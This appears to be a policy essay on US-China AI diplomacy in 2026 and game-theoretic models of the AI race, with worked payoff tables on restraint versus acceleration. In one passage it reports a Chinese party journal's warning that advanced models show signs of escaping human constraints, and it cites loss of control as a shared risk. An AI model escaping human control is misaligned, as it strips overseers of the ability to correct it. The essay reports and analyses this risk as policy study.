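Trump visited Beijing in May. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two countries would draw up a protocol on AI best practices, meant to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. The Cipher Brief (2026) quotes him as saying that such talks were possible "because we are in the lead". He doubted that China would have held the same discussions if it had been as far ahead.

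*Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Beijing wanted talks in order to buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising, while American specialists were less sure what the new channels would achieve.

In September Xi went to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents among the results. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

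Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told the summit that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He opposed anything that would "control and stifle" it, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep it under human control, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.

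The next day Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that this had "nothing to do with competition". He added that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Earlier that week the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

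None of these agreements requires either country to slow down, just as the 1963 test ban left both superpowers free to test underground. The two governments may have avoided limits because of the lead, or because agreements that require little of either side are the easiest to reach.

### The Paris Call and other appeals

On 9 November the French government published the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that they promised shutdown mechanisms, but that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak. The call set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

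Fear of losing ground in AI is a weak explanation for the governments' absence, because the text set no limits and so would not have changed anyone's position in the race. The governments may have worried that it would lead to stricter rules. But the race alone cannot explain why OpenAI and Anthropic signed and Google did not, since all three compete in it.

The United States was more willing to join an agreement that protected its lead. In mid-November, it agreed with eight partners to identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026).

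On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

The same month, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay suggests that at least some people in the party take the danger seriously, but it does not commit the government to anything.

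AI companies and their leaders have cited the race as a reason to support limits, as Anthropic did over chip sales to China, and to oppose them, as Mark Zuckerberg did. Views can differ even within one company. Abraham, Kavner and Moon note in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that Google co-founder Sergey Brin pressed the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI, while Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, urged caution.

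### RAND's model of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND model the race as a single choice. Two countries each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives a payoff *A*. The other receives a payoff *B*, because it can still adopt the technology later.

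If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls below one half, to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which represents dangers such as an AI that nobody can control, new weapons of mass destruction, or a conflict between great powers.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 8. The table gives Arden's expected payoff first and Borland's second.

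| | Borland holds back | Borland accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Arden holds back | 70, 70 | 50, 74 |
| Arden accelerates | 74, 50 | 62, 62 |

Arden does better by accelerating, whatever Borland does. It gets 74 instead of 70 if Borland holds back, and 62 instead of 50 if Borland accelerates. The same is true of Borland, so both accelerate and get 62, although both would get 70 if they both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

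Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*, or 20 percentage points here, whatever its rival does. The improvement is worth:

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) = 0.2 × 60 = 12

If the shared cost is less than 12, both countries race. If it is more than 12, neither gains by racing while the other holds back. But both may still race, because a country that holds back alone still bears the shared cost and will probably come second.

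Each country therefore needs some confidence in the other. Holding back saves the shared cost only if the rival holds back too. If *r* is the chance that it will, the payoffs imply that restraint is the better choice when:

*r* × *c* > (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*)

The next table keeps *A* at 100 and *x* at 0.3, and varies the other two figures.

| Value of coming second (*B*) | Shared cost (*c*) | Gain from accelerating, before the cost | Confidence needed in the rival's restraint |
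|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 12 | No level is enough |
| 40 | 20 | 12 | More than 60% |
| 80 | 8 | 4 | More than 50% |
| 80 | 20 | 4 | More than 20% |

With a shared cost of 8, restraint is impossible if leaders think coming second is worth 40, but possible if they think it is worth 80. The danger and the technology are the same in both cases, but the first-mover advantage leaders believe in falls from 60 to 20.

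Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries hold the same beliefs. If their beliefs differ, one government's belief can be enough to cause a race. Suppose Arden's leaders value second place at 40 and Borland's at 80, with a shared cost of 8. Arden accelerates whatever Borland does. Borland would have preferred mutual restraint, but it accelerates because Arden will. This happens even if Arden's leaders are wrong about the prize.

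The RAND team cites evidence that the United States concentrates on building the most advanced models, while China concentrates on putting AI to use. If China expects to gain mainly from adoption, it may have less to fear than the United States from coming second in the AI race.

Beliefs about the shared harm from acceleration matter just as much. The model assumes that acceleration does net harm, so both countries always prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Leaders who see AI as almost wholly good might disagree. The author's comment on the LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a "deadlock", in which both sides think catastrophe so unlikely that they would rather race than pause together. Better verification would not lead them to an agreement, because neither wants one.

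The model also assumes that a race between two countries is no more dangerous than acceleration by one, so if Borland is already racing, Arden adds no risk by joining. Suppose instead that the shared cost rises from 8 to 25 when both accelerate. With second place worth 40, Arden would get 45 by joining the race and 50 by holding back, so it should hold back even though Borland does not.

### Repeated choices and sabotage

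In a second version, the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until then they earn something from ordinary AI. With the first table's figures, accelerating is worth 4 more than holding back when AGI arrives (12 − 8). If holding back earns 1 more in each round without AGI, restraint is stable only when the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below 20 per cent. Restraint therefore becomes harder as leaders come to think AGI is nearer. The assumption that holding back earns more is doubtful, because companies that move faster may win more customers.

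If countries can change how fast they develop AI, each can threaten to accelerate permanently once the other does. The threat works only if each can detect the other's cheating, so the RAND team emphasises verification.

In Root's model, the two countries face a harsher choice, between cooperation and sabotage. Their economies would grow fastest if both cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other no matter what the other does, so the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated rounds, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable.

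Cooperation could become possible once Root includes risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI to others. It would then support nonproliferation, also the purpose of the protocol Bessent announced in May.

*The Suicide Region* notes that in investment theory, extreme uncertainty normally leads investors to delay, yet the United States and China are accelerating AI development while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this by modelling the race as a contest to move first.

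### Should the leader press on?

A country with a short lead may want to use it before it disappears. In January 2026 US defense secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy stating that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly. Bessent's November comments about keeping the lead follow similar reasoning.

This argument works only if extending a lead by a few months brings a lasting advantage. According to The Cipher Brief, a three-month lead is almost meaningless militarily because armed forces need years to absorb AI. The argument is much stronger if AGI arrives suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive advantage, but nobody has shown that this will happen.

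Pressing on may not lengthen the American lead either, because Chinese developers learn from American models and can progress faster when American developers do. During the Cold War, American officials wanted to keep their lead in MIRVs, but it became a liability.

A secure lead gives a country less reason to accelerate. In the RAND example, a country already 95 per cent likely to be first could gain at most 0.05 × 60 = 3 by accelerating, less than the shared loss of 8. A country therefore has the most reason to accelerate when the race is close, which is also when its rival has the most to gain from racing.

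### Should the leader negotiate while it is ahead?

Bessent's remark in Beijing can also support the opposite policy, though he did not draw that conclusion. If China negotiates because the United States is ahead, the United States should seek limits now, before its position weakens.

The 2026 summits provide little evidence that the lead produced concessions. In Shenzhen, Xi was the one who pressed for more coordination on safety, so he apparently needed little persuading to discuss it. China might have been less interested if it had been ahead, as Bessent supposed, but there is no way to check that.

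Chips are a more promising source of bargaining power, since CSIS thinks Beijing wants to avoid export controls. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, but Beijing was steering them towards Chinese chips. In November Bessent said orders were still scarce. The US may therefore win few concessions by offering H200s, though it might win more by offering better chips.

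Bessent also thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". If he is right, American bargaining power over chips will last much longer than a lead of a few months in models, so the United States has less reason to hurry. But if Chinese chipmakers are closer than he thinks, waiting could leave it with less bargaining power.

### Will the follower refuse a freeze?

Chinese leaders could object to an AI freeze on the same grounds Stalin had for rejecting the Baruch Plan. However, the United States has not publicly offered them a freeze, and at Shenzhen, Trump objected to international rules more strongly than they did, even though his country is ahead.

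An agreement to freeze AI capabilities at present levels would preserve the American lead, while a common ceiling above what either country has reached would let China catch up. If China stayed seven months behind, it would reach the ceiling seven months after the United States, and the two would then be equal. The United States would give up more under such a ceiling, so it might be the one to refuse.

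Limits on computing power would raise the same problem. Equal limits would require the United States to give up more because it has far more computing power, while limits proportional to what each country already has would preserve the US advantage. China's general support for safety therefore does not show which limits it would accept, and a country that wants time to catch up has a strong reason to favour slowing the leader.

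### Telling stated motives from real ones

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted the United States to move faster on AI because China might overtake it. In 2026 American officials still wanted to move fast, but now because the United States was ahead and had to stay there. This change could mean that officials favour speed anyway and use the lead to justify it. But it doesn't prove that, because in a close race both the leader and the follower have reason to accelerate.

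Reactions to specific offers would be better evidence. If American leaders mainly fear losing their lead, they should consider a verifiable limit that preserves it. If they reject that too, commercial interests or a general dislike of international rules would better explain their position. If Chinese leaders mainly object to permanent inferiority, they should reject a freeze but consider a ceiling they could reach. If they refuse both, they might object to inspection, as Stalin probably did, or expect to take the lead.

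Actions that require a government to give something up would also be better evidence of its beliefs than speeches. A government that believes the warnings in Qiushi should be willing to slow its own developers or open some of their work to inspection, not just ask its rival to do so. Proposals for showing restraint through sacrifice follow the same logic. Internal records would be the best evidence, but historians had to wait decades for those from the Cold War. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
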